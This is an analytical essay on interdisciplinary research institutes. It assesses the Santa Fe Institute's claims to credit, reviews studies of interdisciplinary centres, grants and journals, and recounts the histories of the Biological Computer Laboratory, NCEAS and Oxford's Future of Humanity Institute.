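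A platform serves established scientists better than beginners, since a postdoctoral fellow has no secure job to return to. Feliciangeli found that researchers in Vienna valued the freedom but struggled to feel at home. Li Vigni's evidence supports the view that the platform was good for the field's ideas, which spread widely, but gives less reason to think it was good for people who needed a career in the field.

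### What the institute can claim

Jerry Sabloff (2014), then the institute's president, wrote in a local newspaper that its scientists had made "foundational contributions" to complexity economics, evolutionary computation, computational immunology, information theory and network theory, among other fields. Some of these fields are much older than the institute. Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948, and Holland's genetic algorithms also predate the institute.

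Li Vigni lists about a dozen methods that complexity scientists share, including cellular automata, network theory and statistical physics. He says that all except Christopher Langton's kind of agent-based model came from outside the institute and predate it. He is slightly wrong about the dates, since self-organised criticality is three years younger than the institute, though it also came from outside. The institute contributed mostly by developing these methods, applying them in unusual places and teaching them together.

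The institute has also selected older papers as the field's foundations in *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*, where leading researchers comment on them. SFI Press has announced the fourth volume (*David C. Krakauer*). Holme (2024), in *Salon des refusés*, objected that many of the papers did not start research that led to today's complexity science, and that some founded quite different subjects. He acknowledged that the editors had considered only journal articles, which ruled out some candidates. The collection may be a good introduction to the field's ideas, but it is not a reliable history of who influenced whom.

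### Why paper counts mislead

Counting the papers that carry the institute's name can overstate its share of the work, because most of its affiliates are external faculty, who are seldom there. Suppose 100 of them each publish six papers a year, all carrying the institute's name, but spend only four weeks of a 48-week working year there. The count would be 600 papers, but dividing credit by working time would give the institute only 50.

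Time is not a perfect measure either, because a short conversation can start years of work. Counting papers that carry the institute's name can miss its influence entirely, and might leave out Thomas Sargent's work with Holland's learning programs, for example.

A further problem with citation counts is that the institute picks people who are already good. Suppose a professor's papers received 80 citations each before she joined the external faculty, in a field where the average is 40. If her later papers also receive 80, the institute has not changed her work, but a table of its affiliates would still show those papers at twice the average. Statistical studies of other research centres deal with this by comparing members with similar scientists outside.

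### Three grades of credit

Without such a comparison for Santa Fe, the best available method is to ask how each result began. Three grades are enough for most cases:

- **Begun before arrival.** The researcher already had the idea, and the institute gave it time, money or an audience.
- **Partners who met there.** The institute brought the researchers together and the result came from their collaboration. This is the strongest claim of the three.
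- **Affiliation only.** The researcher had a formal link with the institute, but the idea, the colleagues and the resources came from elsewhere.

Applied to the main results in economics, scaling, networks, genes and HIV, the grades look like this:

| Result | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur's theory of increasing returns | Begun before arrival | He was working on it by 1982 and first heard of the institute in 1987 |
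| Artificial stock market | Partners who met there, probably | Arthur and Holland built it with colleagues in the institute's economics programme |
| Scaling law for animals | Partners who met there | West recalled that an administrator at the institute introduced him to Brown and Enquist |
| Scaling laws for cities | Doubtful | West extended his earlier work, but it is unclear how he and Bettencourt came to collaborate |
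| Girvan and Newman's method for finding groups | Partners who met there, possibly | Both had links with the institute, but also with Cornell |
| Kauffman's Boolean networks | Begun before arrival | He published the model in 1969 |
| Speed of HIV's multiplication | Affiliation only, on present evidence | Perelson worked at Los Alamos and his clinical colleagues in New York |

Some work does not fit the grades. Arthur devised the El Farol problem alone during his Santa Fe years, so he neither brought it with him nor found a partner for it there. The institute still deserves substantial credit, because the problem grew out of questions that researchers in the economics programme were asking. Newman's study of scientific co-authorship, which he did as a resident, is a similar case.

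The theory of metabolic scaling is the clearest case of work by partners who met through the institute, but its precise mechanism has not held up. The work on HIV probably did the most practical good, but the institute has the weakest claim to it. The institute's record of originating good ideas is therefore weaker than its list of famous affiliates suggests. It has a better record of finding people with promising ideas and giving them an audience and new colleagues.

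### Evidence that would settle the doubtful cases

Dates would settle most of the doubtful entries. The method of finding groups depends on whether Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman first met in Santa Fe or through Cornell, which Newman left in 1996. For the stock market work, letters from before September 1987 could show whether Arthur and Holland already knew each other. Early drafts and emails might do the same for the work on cities. Interviewers should ask each partner separately, since people who have spent twenty years telling the story of a lucky meeting may no longer remember it accurately.

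The HIV entry could move up a grade if either of Perelson's collaborators, Avidan Neumann or David Ho, came to him through the institute's immunology programme. They may have, since he ran the programme for years before the 1995 paper. The institute would then have had a real part in one of the more useful calculations in modern medicine. The proceedings of his 1987 workshop name the contributors, and the papers' acknowledgements and any surviving visitor records at the institute could show who else took part in the programme.

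Documents can show where two people met, but not whether they would have met anyway. West and the ecologists worked only about a hundred miles apart and might eventually have met without the institute. The best evidence would come from researchers the institute nearly invited. If they formed as many productive interdisciplinary partnerships as those who came, the institute's introductions made little difference.

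## What do studies of interdisciplinary centres show?

Researchers have compared some interdisciplinary centres, mostly inside American universities, with outsiders, but no such comparison exists for Santa Fe. Social scientists have also studied teams, grants and papers that combine disciplines. They had hundreds or thousands of cases, so they could measure patterns that one institute's history can only suggest.

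### How a centre can look better than it is

The main difficulty for these studies is the one that distorts the institute's own citation counts, that a centre picks people who are already good. Statisticians call it selection bias, and it is harder to remove when the recruits are still on the rise. Suppose that in the three years before joining a centre they published 2, 3 and 4 papers each, and in the three years afterwards 5, 6 and 7. The director could truthfully tell donors that members had doubled their output, from an average of 3 papers a year to 6. To check whether the centre caused this, an evaluator needs people who didn't join:

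| Group | Papers in each of the three years before | Papers in each of the three years after | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7 | +3 |
| Typical outsiders | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 0 |
| Outsiders who had been rising as fast | 2, 3, 4 | 5, 5, 5 | +2 |

Members gained one paper a year from the centre, compared with outsiders whose output had been rising just as fast beforehand. A comparison with typical outsiders puts the gain at three papers a year, which is too high. Those outsiders had the same average output as the members beforehand, but their output was flat while the members' was rising.

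Matching, which pairs each member with an outsider who looked the same beforehand, therefore has to account for the direction of a career as well as its level, which requires several years of data from before each person joined. Even then, an evaluator can match people only on recorded information. A selection committee may learn in an interview that a candidate has an excellent idea that has not yet produced a paper, and the centre may then appear to have caused the later success. A centre can also appear to have harmed its members if it picked them after one exceptionally good year, because their output will probably fall back to normal.

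### The Stanford centres

In *Superstars in the making?*, Biancani, Dahlander and colleagues (2018) used Stanford University records from 1993 to 2014 to test whether professors with weak or strong ties to the university's interdisciplinary centres in one year did more in the next. They counted publications, grants, inventions, students taught, awards, press mentions and money raised. The centres recruited people who were already productive. Members' activity then rose further, and by more than it did for people who joined departments or took older kinds of interdisciplinary post, such as a joint appointment in two departments.

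The Stanford study measures outcomes a year after membership, so the supposed cause comes before the effect, but a year is too short to rule out other explanations. A professor may join a centre because she has just won a large grant, and the papers funded by the grant will come out after she joins. Some of the outcomes are also things that centres are meant to provide. Universities set up many of them partly to attract donors, and a centre can get its members into the newspapers by hiring a press officer. The study is good evidence that centres help their members, but weaker evidence that they improve the members' science.

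Another study of the same university shows how hard it is to separate a centre's effect from that of its star researchers. *Streams of Thought*, by Rawlings, McFarland and colleagues, traced the flow of published references among 1,007 Stanford professors from 1997 to 2006. The parts of the university became better connected, but star researchers led the change, and the flow of ideas became more concentrated around them. A centre that recruited those researchers would look like the source of the connections.

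*Encouraging Innovation* (2022) reports that professors who won one university's internal grants for interdisciplinary teams were no more or less likely than other professors to be "superstars". Whether a scheme selects stars may depend on how people join it. Professors could apply for those grants, whereas Santa Fe invites its external faculty, so Santa Fe's selection problem is probably at least as bad as Stanford's.

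### Fewer papers, more citations

*Prominent but Less Productive* (Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, 2015) is the most detailed study of how interdisciplinary work affects careers. It covers 854 scientists at 52 centres supported jointly by the National Science Foundation (NSF) and private companies. The study scored about 32,000 of their papers by the fields of the papers each one cited. The score is roughly the average distance between the fields of two references picked at random. If half of a paper's references are to chemical engineering and half to civil engineering, and the two fields have a similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the paper scores only 0.1. If the second half are to anthropology instead, and the similarity between anthropology and chemical engineering is zero, it scores 0.5.

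A scientist whose work was more interdisciplinary than that of 80% of the sample published 24 papers and received 297 citations, against 26 papers and 253 citations for a scientist at the 20% mark. But the unwritten papers would have attracted citations too, and with this loss included, the overall effect on citations was slightly negative. Citations to interdisciplinary papers also varied more, with more hits and more flops. Among the 647 scientists who had written at least two papers of each sort, the standard deviation of citations was 30.4 for their more interdisciplinary papers and 24.2 for the others.

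Leahey's team think interdisciplinary scientists publish fewer papers because they have to learn a distant field and make themselves understood. Hostile reviewers do not seem to be the cause, since the team checked 711 articles in two journals and found no link between an article's interdisciplinarity score and its time under review. Three findings suggest the team's explanation is right but don't prove it. The loss was smaller when the same co-authors worked together repeatedly. Scientists who wrote in several fields but kept each paper within one published more than others. Citing many fields did not reduce output unless the fields were far apart.

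Some of the papers in the study dated from before the centres opened, so Leahey and colleagues could also test the effect of centres by comparing the five years before a centre's founding with the five years after. Interdisciplinary papers became neither easier to produce nor more visible. The method controls for fixed differences between people, such as ability, but not for careers that were already rising.

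The study's main weakness is that everyone in the sample belonged to a centre. The members were older, more often men and more productive than American scientists in general. The team partly found the same pattern elsewhere. In a national survey, academics who worked outside the field of their doctorate reported fewer publications, and the Stanford group had earlier found that professors published less after taking a joint appointment.

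On his blog, Henrich Greve, a scholar of organisations, concluded from the study that people tell stories about the great successes of interdisciplinary research and forget those who tried it and failed. Philip Anderson's argument for founding the institute also left out those who failed.

### Unusual combinations

In a 2013 article in *Science*, Brian Uzzi and colleagues tested a related idea on a far larger scale by analysing the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. For every pair of journals that a paper cited together, they worked out whether the pair occurred more or less often than it would by chance. Two physics journals are a common pair, for example, while a physics journal and a poetry journal are a rare one.

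Papers with mostly very conventional pairings and a few rare ones did best. They were about twice as likely as the average paper to be among the most cited 5%. Leahey's team, using measures Uzzi gave them, found the same pattern in their own sample, along with a separate benefit from citing distant fields.

This pattern fits Mark Newman's work with a sociologist better than it fits the search for a general theory of complexity, which aimed to join many fields at once. But unusual references may not cause papers to be cited more. Strong teams may both read widely and write papers that people want to cite, in which case adding a few unusual references to a weak paper would not help it.

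### How the Keck initiative assessed its own grants

Leahey's team borrowed its score from Alan Porter and colleagues, who had developed it to evaluate the National Academies Keck Futures Initiative. For 15 years this American programme held conferences on interdisciplinary subjects and gave small grants to people who wanted to follow up the ideas. The National Academies' *Collaborations of Consequence* (2018) describes how the programme assessed itself, and illustrates how little a funder can learn from its own grants alone.

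The evaluators began with 14 projects on smart prosthetics, such as artificial limbs that give their users a sense of touch. The grants ran from 2007 to 2009. In December 2011 the evaluators could find only 14 papers, which came from seven of the projects, and only ten of the papers acknowledged the initiative's money. The papers had an average score of 0.69, the same as a random sample from biomedical engineering and higher than the 0.60 of a neuroscience sample. The evaluators concluded that the score might not be exceptional. Papers with higher scores tended to get more citations, but with only 14 papers the correlation of 0.40 could easily be chance. The evaluators also did not adjust for how long each paper had been out.

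Expert reviewers also read the projects' results, and did not always agree with the scores. They gave high marks for integration to Potter and Carmena's project on feeding a limb's sense of position directly into the brain, but its three papers scored 0.74, 0.68 and 0.62, close to the average. They thought Gerald Loeb's project on touch sensors was not especially integrative, yet its two papers scored 0.74 and 0.84. One of these appeared in a robotics journal and drew heavily on neuroscience, but none of the 24 papers that had cited it by then came from neuroscience journals. A reference list shows what a researcher borrowed from another field but not whether the researcher combined it with anything, and the same doubt applies to every figure from Leahey's study.

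By August 2018, 179 papers had acknowledged the initiative's support, and other papers had cited them 6,442 times, about 36 times each. These figures don't show how much the grants contributed, because most of the papers also acknowledged other funders, including the NSF and the National Institutes of Health, and the calculation has no comparison group. Applicants who narrowly missed a grant would have provided one. If their papers also averaged 36 citations, the initiative's judges had chosen good scientists but the grants had done little to improve their work. The evaluators were careful about the limits of counting citations, and pointed out that risky projects often lead to no paper at all.

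### Is it the disciplines or the distance?

Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler asked whether collaborations struggle because their members come from different fields or because they work in different places. They surveyed 62 interdisciplinary projects funded by the NSF. Projects spread over more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good results, but projects with many disciplines did as well as those with few.

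In *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2007) report on 491 NSF collaborations. The projects that did best were those whose investigators divided up the tasks clearly and shared what they knew. The projects' results included new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Projects that involved more universities did less of this coordinating and achieved less.

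These findings rely on investigators' reports on their own projects, and people who enjoyed a collaboration may remember its results as better than they were. The first finding also seems to conflict with the Leahey team's finding that working across distant fields slows researchers down, but the two teams measured different things. Cummings and Kiesler counted the disciplines in a project and its results of every kind, while Leahey's team measured how far apart the cited fields were and counted papers. A project could train many students and build a useful tool while publishing papers slowly.

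### Grant panels

An interdisciplinary project also has to win money, usually from panels of specialists. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) examined all 18,476 proposals, funded and rejected, submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme between 2010 and 2014. Applicants had to choose codes for their projects from a list of 1,238 research fields and give each code a percentage. The biologists who ran the study used a formula that ecologists use to measure species diversity to score how interdisciplinary each proposal was. A project that combined biology and art scored higher than one that combined biochemistry and genetics.

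The team's fitted line gives a proposal in a single field a 20.5% chance of funding, and a proposal with the highest possible interdisciplinarity score a 14.7% chance. The penalty appeared in nearly every field, and remained after the team controlled for the kind of university, the number of investigators and the proposal's main field. *A measure of knowledge flow between specific fields* reports that other researchers had found similar bias at American federal agencies, but lacked a complete set of proposals to test it on.

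The figures cannot show whether the panels were unfair, because interdisciplinary proposals might on average be less focused, as Bromham and colleagues accepted. Marco Seeber and colleagues found a smaller penalty for these proposals where panels were not organised by discipline, which suggests that the panels are at least part of the cause.

The penalty may not last. In 2021 Ye Sun and colleagues analysed 44,419 grants that Britain's research councils had awarded between 2006 and 2018. They matched researchers who had a record of interdisciplinary grants with similar specialists. The interdisciplinary researchers published papers with less impact at first, but went on to win more grants and more money. Matching makes this better evidence than a simple comparison, but everyone in the data had already won a grant. The study leaves out people who tried an interdisciplinary career, never got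 funding and gave up, so it doesn't measure the full risk of such a career for a young scientist.

Interdisciplinary research does not always need an interdisciplinary grant. In *Interdisciplinary Papers Supported by Disciplinary Grants Garner Deep and Broad Scientific Impact*, Park, Maity and colleagues (2026) studied papers that combined fields but were funded by grants meant for one. If there are many such papers, the success rate of openly interdisciplinary proposals understates how much interdisciplinary research is funded.

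### What journals accept

Until recently, nobody had direct, large-scale evidence of how journals treat interdisciplinary papers, because researchers could see only published papers. If editors rejected all but the best interdisciplinary papers, the published ones would get many citations and make the whole category look excellent. This is selection bias again, and it could explain part of the citation gain that Leahey's team found.

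*Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) used records from the Institute of Physics's publishing arm to study 128,950 manuscripts, including rejected ones, submitted to 62 science and technology journals between 2018 and 2022. It distinguished interdisciplinary topics, judged from a manuscript's title and abstract, from interdisciplinary knowledge bases, judged from its references. Earlier studies had treated the two as one. For example, an article on the physics of elections that cites only physicists would be interdisciplinary mainly in its topic, while an article about magnets that borrows a method from ecology would be interdisciplinary mainly in its knowledge base.

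The table gives the change, in percentage points, that went with a rise of one standard deviation in each measure:

| More interdisciplinary in | Chance of positive reviews | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| References | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Title and abstract | −0.4 | −1.2 |

These effects are modest, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge. Papers on unusual topics faced no penalty if their references were equally wide-ranging, or if the publisher classed the journal as interdisciplinary. Misha Teplitskiy suggested to Hindi (2025), in *Study*, that a paper with a mixed topic has to please several audiences, while wide-ranging references show that its authors drew on a larger pool of information. The results are associations, so part of the effect may come from differences in quality or in authors' choice of journal. They also come from a single publisher with roots in physics.

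The distinction helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Bromham based her scores on how applicants labelled their projects, which is closer to topic, and found a penalty. Leahey based hers on references and found no sign of a penalty in review. Xiang and colleagues make this argument about the wider literature, and their own data support it.

Averages can hide bad experiences in particular fields. Software engineers who answered the survey in *Not real or too soft?* (2025) said that journals and conferences often judged their interdisciplinary work out of scope, and that reviewers lacked the expertise to assess it. They advised colleagues to let the author from the journal's own field lead the paper, and a few suggested becoming established before trying this kind of work. The survey cannot show how common such rejections are, since people with a grievance are probably more likely to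 answer. Citation evidence also points to differences between fields. According to an article published by Information Matters, interdisciplinary papers in mathematics and chemistry, where they are rare, need a broader base of knowledge to match the impact of ordinary papers, while those in psychology and biology do not.

### Which findings apply to Santa Fe

The most consistent finding is that research joining distant fields takes longer and produces more variable results. Working repeatedly with the same partners reduces these drawbacks, as does dividing the work clearly. These findings should hold wherever the researchers work, including at the institute.

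Studies of interdisciplinary centres count against the Santa Fe Institute's reliance on short stays. Members of a working group are in the same place while it meets, but afterwards they return to many different universities, the arrangement that Cummings and Kiesler found hardest to coordinate. The collaborations that last, such as Geoffrey West's with the ecologists in nearby Albuquerque, may be the ones whose members could continue to meet. Research on ecologists who met in small groups at a synthesis centre offers a closer comparison with the institute's way of working than any of these studies.

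Studies disagree about whether centres help partly because they count different things as help. The Stanford centres seem to have increased their members' activity, including funding and publicity. The centres in Leahey's study did not make interdisciplinary papers easier to write or more often cited. Both could be true of the same centre if it brings money and attention but its members still learn one another's subjects as slowly as they would elsewhere.

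The Stanford result is the hardest to apply to Santa Fe because it concerns professors with permanent jobs who joined a centre while staying in their departments, and whose new colleagues worked on the same campus. Santa Fe's external faculty are in a somewhat similar position, but they do not share a campus. Its postdoctoral fellows have no home department, and no study here follows people like them through a free-standing institute. The Australian result matters less to Santa Fe than to a university centre because most of Santa Fe's money comes from private donors, who can fund an idea without sending it to a panel from a single discipline.

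Leahey's figures suggest that a fellow loses little output. Someone who would otherwise publish six papers in three years would publish about half a paper fewer. The greater variability is a more serious problem for fellows. An institute can succeed with a few famous results even if most of its work is forgotten, but a fellow whose one project fails during a three-year term has to find a job on the strength of their other work.

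The studies count papers, grants, citations and reviewers' scores. None of them measures whether a result was right or still in use ten years later. By their measures, the edge of chaos and the 1997 paper on metabolic scaling would both count as major successes of interdisciplinary research, although neither fully held up in later tests.

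## Why did some other interdisciplinary institutes last and others close?

Studies of university centres mostly follow scientists for a few years and don't ask why a whole institute survives or closes. Histories of single institutes are better evidence on that question, and three are useful to compare with Santa Fe's. The Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois took up self-organisation a quarter of a century before the Santa Fe Institute was founded, and closed in the mid-1970s. The National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis in California has brought small groups of scientists together since 1995. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford studied long-run dangers to humanity from 2005 until the university closed it in 2024. All three became well known enough for people to write about them, so the comparison leaves out institutes that failed quickly and quietly.

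### The Biological Computer Laboratory

Heinz von Foerster had an unusual background for the head of a university laboratory. After the war he worked in Vienna for a telecommunications company and a radio station, where he reported on science and politics. He had no doctorate because in 1944 he could not provide the proof of "Aryan" descent required for one. According to the historian Müller's *A Brief History of the BCL*, von Foerster's small book about memory reached the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who invited him to the Macy conferences in 1949. There the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann, the anthropologist Margaret Mead and others discussed cybernetics, the study of how animals and machines steer themselves by responding to the effects of their own actions.

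The conferences ended in 1953. Von Foerster, by then a professor of electrical engineering at Illinois, wanted to carry on their work, and transistors were replacing the electron tubes he studied. He spent a sabbatical learning physiology, and the university then let him open the laboratory on 1 January 1958. He wanted to analyse how living things process information and to build machines on the same principles.

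He recruited his staff by invitation, often through friends from the conferences. By 1965 he had brought in seven visiting research professors, including Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who had written a classic textbook on cybernetics, and the philosopher Gotthard Günther. Both later got permanent professorships. Students earned wages on research projects, and for the first ten years the laboratory did almost no teaching.

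The laboratory became known for its meetings. *Spontaneity and Control* (Hancock, 2024) describes its 1960 symposium on self-organisation, which Friedrich Hayek attended long before his ideas about markets appealed to some of Santa Fe's donors. Stafford Beer, who worked for a British steel company, proposed an automatic factory controlled by a colony of animals. Changes in the market would change the animals' surroundings, and their reactions would steer production. Beer later tried this with water fleas, feeding them iron filings so that they would respond to an electromagnet, but the experiment failed because the fleas excreted the iron faster than he could get them to eat it. The idea still impressed Hayek, according to Beer's diary, and IBM was among the companies that asked for the text.

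The laboratory also built machines. Müller considers the Numarete, which von Foerster described at a conference in 1960, the most interesting. It counted the objects placed in front of it. An ordinary computer of the time would have examined one point after another, but the Numarete's light-sensitive cells worked in parallel. Suppose a simplified version has a single row of cells reading 0110101110, where 1 is a cell in shadow and 0 is a cell in the light. Each cell checks whether it is in shadow and its left-hand neighbour is lit. Three cells pass this test, one for each object, and all the cells can check at once. Parallel computing later became standard, but none of the laboratory's machines got beyond a prototype, so the laboratory deserves credit for having the idea early but not for creating the industry.

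The laboratory's other results were mixed. Von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula in *Science* that they had fitted to the history of the world's population. Müller says it outperformed ordinary demographic forecasts into the 1980s. But it implied that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, and growth has slowed a great deal since they published it. At the laboratory, the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana worked out part of his theory of autopoiesis, which defines a living thing as a system that continually produces its own parts. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann later made related ideas of von Foerster's central to his account of society.

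### How the military money ran out

Von Foerster depended on outside money. Müller reprints a list of the laboratory's 25 grants and contracts, of which the Air Force gave 15 and the Army and Navy one each. The Navy's contract began on the day the laboratory opened. The armed forces had large budgets for basic research at the time, and the laboratory never supplied them with anything they used. Counting the grants in force at the start of selected years shows how the support shrank:

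| On 1 January | Military grants | Other grants |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2 | 1 |
| 1964 | 4 | 1 |
| 1968 | 4 | 2 |
| 1970 | 2 | 1 |
| 1972 | 1 | 0 |
| 1973 | 0 | 0 |
| 1974 | 0 | 1 |

Müller blames the laboratory's decline on the Mansfield Amendment, a 1969 law that barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a clear military purpose. But five of the six grants of January 1968 had run out by the end of September 1969, before the law can have had much effect, and the Air Force gave the laboratory a new two-year grant in October 1970. The law probably made old grants harder to replace rather than cutting off the money at once. By late 1970 the laboratory had a single sponsor, and after that grant ended in September 1972, it had none for eleven months.

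Von Foerster looked for other funding. He proposed a computer system that the public could question in ordinary language from terminals near their homes, and that would add their questions to its store of knowledge. Müller compares it to the early, non-commercial idea of the internet. The expert reviewers each judged it from their own field. A specialist in perception thought the machines could not cope with human thinking, a computer expert wanted a different programming language, and a third reviewer found the plan "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction". Reviews like these could explain the lower success rate of interdisciplinary proposals in Australia, although these reviewers may also have been right, since nobody could build such a system in 1972.

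The laboratory was also losing support on campus. In the late 1960s its staff began to teach, and students on a course in "heuristics" produced a joint publication that mentioned drugs and sex. Parents protested, and von Foerster had to justify himself at a hearing, which may have made the university less willing to rescue him. In June 1974 he asked to retire. *Of Phantom Limbs and Foreign Bodies* (Open Humanities Press, 2013) calls the retirement unwanted, which broadly fits Müller's account that he asked to go because he saw no hope of money. The laboratory wound down over the next two years, and the University of Illinois dates its end to 1976.

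The laboratory would have been hard to hand over to a successor. Maturana could not remember anything like a laboratory meeting. Von Foerster talked to every group and understood them all, but the groups did not all understand one another. After he left, he moved to California and lectured to family therapists, who took up theories that engineers had ignored. Management consultants later took them up too. Müller's history relies heavily on interviews with von Foerster and on von Foerster's private archive, so it is probably biased toward him in places.

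### The ecologists who reuse data

Ecologists usually measure small plots for a few years, because that is what one team can manage. By the 1990s they had thousands of these data sets and little time to combine them. In 1995 the NSF funded the National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis (NCEAS) at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to do so. NCEAS collects no new measurements, so, like the Santa Fe Institute, it is cheap to run because it needs no laboratories.

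A few researchers propose a question to NCEAS. If the centre accepts, they invite about a dozen people, who bring their data to Santa Barbara for several days. The group argues about how to make the figures comparable, divides up the analysis, and meets again a few times over the next year or two. The centre covers travel and helps with computing, while the members' employers continue to pay their salaries. Some postdoctoral researchers and professors on sabbatical work at the centre for longer. Santa Fe uses its visitors in much the same way, but an NCEAS group usually has a narrower question and a shared set of data.

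The fisheries dispute is a good example of what such groups can do. In 2006 a group led by the marine ecologist Boris Worm projected in *Science* that every fished species would collapse by 2048. It counted a species as collapsed when the catch fell below a tenth of its record. Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist in Seattle, objected strongly because a catch can also fall when a government restricts fishing. The two men then formed a joint group at NCEAS, which added estimates of how many fish were in the sea and the results of research trawls. In 2009 the joint group reported that fishing had eased in five of ten well-studied ecosystems, but that 63% of assessed stocks still needed rebuilding. Neither side could easily have done this alone, because ecologists and fisheries scientists kept different kinds of data and trusted different methods.

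### What made the groups productive

In *Collaboration and Productivity in Scientific Synthesis* (2011), Stephanie Hampton, who worked at the centre, and the sociologist John Parker studied which groups published the most. Parker and others had watched groups at work over ten years, and he and Hampton then tested the patterns statistically across many groups. Groups that spent more time together in person published more papers, as did groups that included a resident of the centre and groups whose members came from more institutions. People who had already worked in several groups at the centre seemed the most promising leaders for new ones.

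The finding about institutions is surprising, because Cummings and Kiesler had found that projects spread over more universities did worse. Several days working with the data in one room may provide the coordination that scattered teams lack, and a resident can continue the work after the visitors leave. If so, short visits are less of a handicap for Santa Fe than the studies of scattered projects suggest, provided that the same people return and the group includes a resident.

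Members who get on well, or whose project is going well, will want to meet again, so success may have caused some of the extra meetings. Like the studies of university centres, this one did not test whether the work was right, and it did not follow groups that the centre had turned down. The researchers knew that the subject needed more work. Parker and the sociologist Edward Hackett led a working group on it, which NCEAS hosted in 2011 and 2012, and Jonathon Cummings and Erin Leahey took part.

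Success was probably uneven too. A similar centre in Tennessee supported more than 50 groups in about a decade, and roughly half of them wrote nearly all of its more than 300 papers.

### Life after the federal grant

The NSF funds centres of this kind for a limited time, and its core grant to NCEAS ended in the early 2010s. The centre survived by becoming less dependent on any one sponsor. It raised money from private foundations, and in 2013 it started a programme of working groups with two conservation charities, The Nature Conservancy and the Wildlife Conservation Society. It also used its skill in handling other people's data to get NSF money again, this time for a specific service. Since 2016 it has run the Arctic Data Center, where scientists with federal grants deposit their measurements from the far north.

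The change left researchers with unusual theoretical questions fewer places to take them, because a conservation charity pays for groups on conservation problems. But it was better than closing, which is what happened to the National Evolutionary Synthesis Center in North Carolina in 2015 when its grant ended. That center had used the same sort of working groups and relied on the same agency, so the format alone was not enough to keep a centre open. NCEAS also had a decade more to become useful to other sponsors, and its subject interests charities and governments more than the theory of evolution does.

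### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with money for three years. This was a small part of the more than £70 million that James Martin, a computing entrepreneur, gave Oxford. According to *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Ough, Bostrom wanted clever people who could work where no clear method existed yet. The institute's main subject was existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out early or permanently loses its potential. According to its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, by its long-serving researcher Sandberg (2024), the plan was to find a neglected topic, show that people could make progress on it, attract others and then let it go.

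The institute began with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They did not have to teach, but their freedom was limited because faculty members from outside the institute sat on the panels that appointed them, and they took on less relevant projects to bring in money. For one of these, the insurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for a study of whether insurers who all use the same catastrophe models could fail together. By Sandberg's figures, the institute received about £4.4 million up to 2016, with 60% from the Martin money, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors, not counting grants from the European Research Council and others.

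In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also worried about catastrophic risks, gave the institute £13.3 million, about three times that sum and the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The institute grew to around 40 staff, including young researchers who came for two years to find their own questions, much as Santa Fe's fellows do.

Its best-known products are books for general readers, above all Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of machines that outthink people, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), on the full range of existential risks. Many of its papers discuss how to estimate the risk of events that have never happened. In a 2010 paper, Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand pointed out that an estimate of any tiny risk is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. To use invented numbers, suppose a review puts the chance that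 a particle accelerator destroys the planet at one in a billion, but one review in a thousand contains a serious mistake. If the true risk is one in 10,000 when the review is mistaken, the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of one in 10 million, a hundred times the review's figure.

In a 2019 paper, Ord, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall estimated an upper limit on the natural risk of human extinction. Our species has existed for about 200,000 years. If asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events had one chance in 14,000 of wiping us out each year, we would have had less than one chance in a million of lasting this long, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower. One objection is that nobody could do the calculation unless our ancestors had survived, and the institute worked for years on how to correct for this. The argument also doesn't show how large the man-made dangers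 are. Sandberg thinks it makes a strong case that they are larger than the natural ones, but that conclusion depends on separate evidence about weapons, diseases and machines.

### Two accounts of the closure

The institute's former staff blame the faculty. Sandberg writes of a "gradual suffocation" by rules and slow decisions. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account. In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. It later allowed some exceptions, but researchers on short contracts left and nobody replaced them, and much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. Jan Kulveit, who had led a project forecasting the first wave of Covid-19, was offered money to extend it to the whole world, but the university could not easily accept the grant, partly because he needed to hire outside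 programmers. The AI governance group, the institute's largest, left the university in 2021 to escape the rules.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, the faculty had decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

Oxford has said little in public. In a statement that Ough reprints, it explained only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided, after doing so, to close the institute. It acknowledged the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field" and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue that work. Bostrom says the university told him it did not have the capacity to manage the institute. The head of the faculty declined to be interviewed.

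Former staff have made the fuller case against the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once its administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail when they should have used the university's system, and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty paid the monthly charges. In 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the programme for young researchers, resigned. In his letter he praised Bostrom's ideas but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not from Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thinks it set the institute back by about a year. The institute also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more independence, which seems to have annoyed Oxford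 further.

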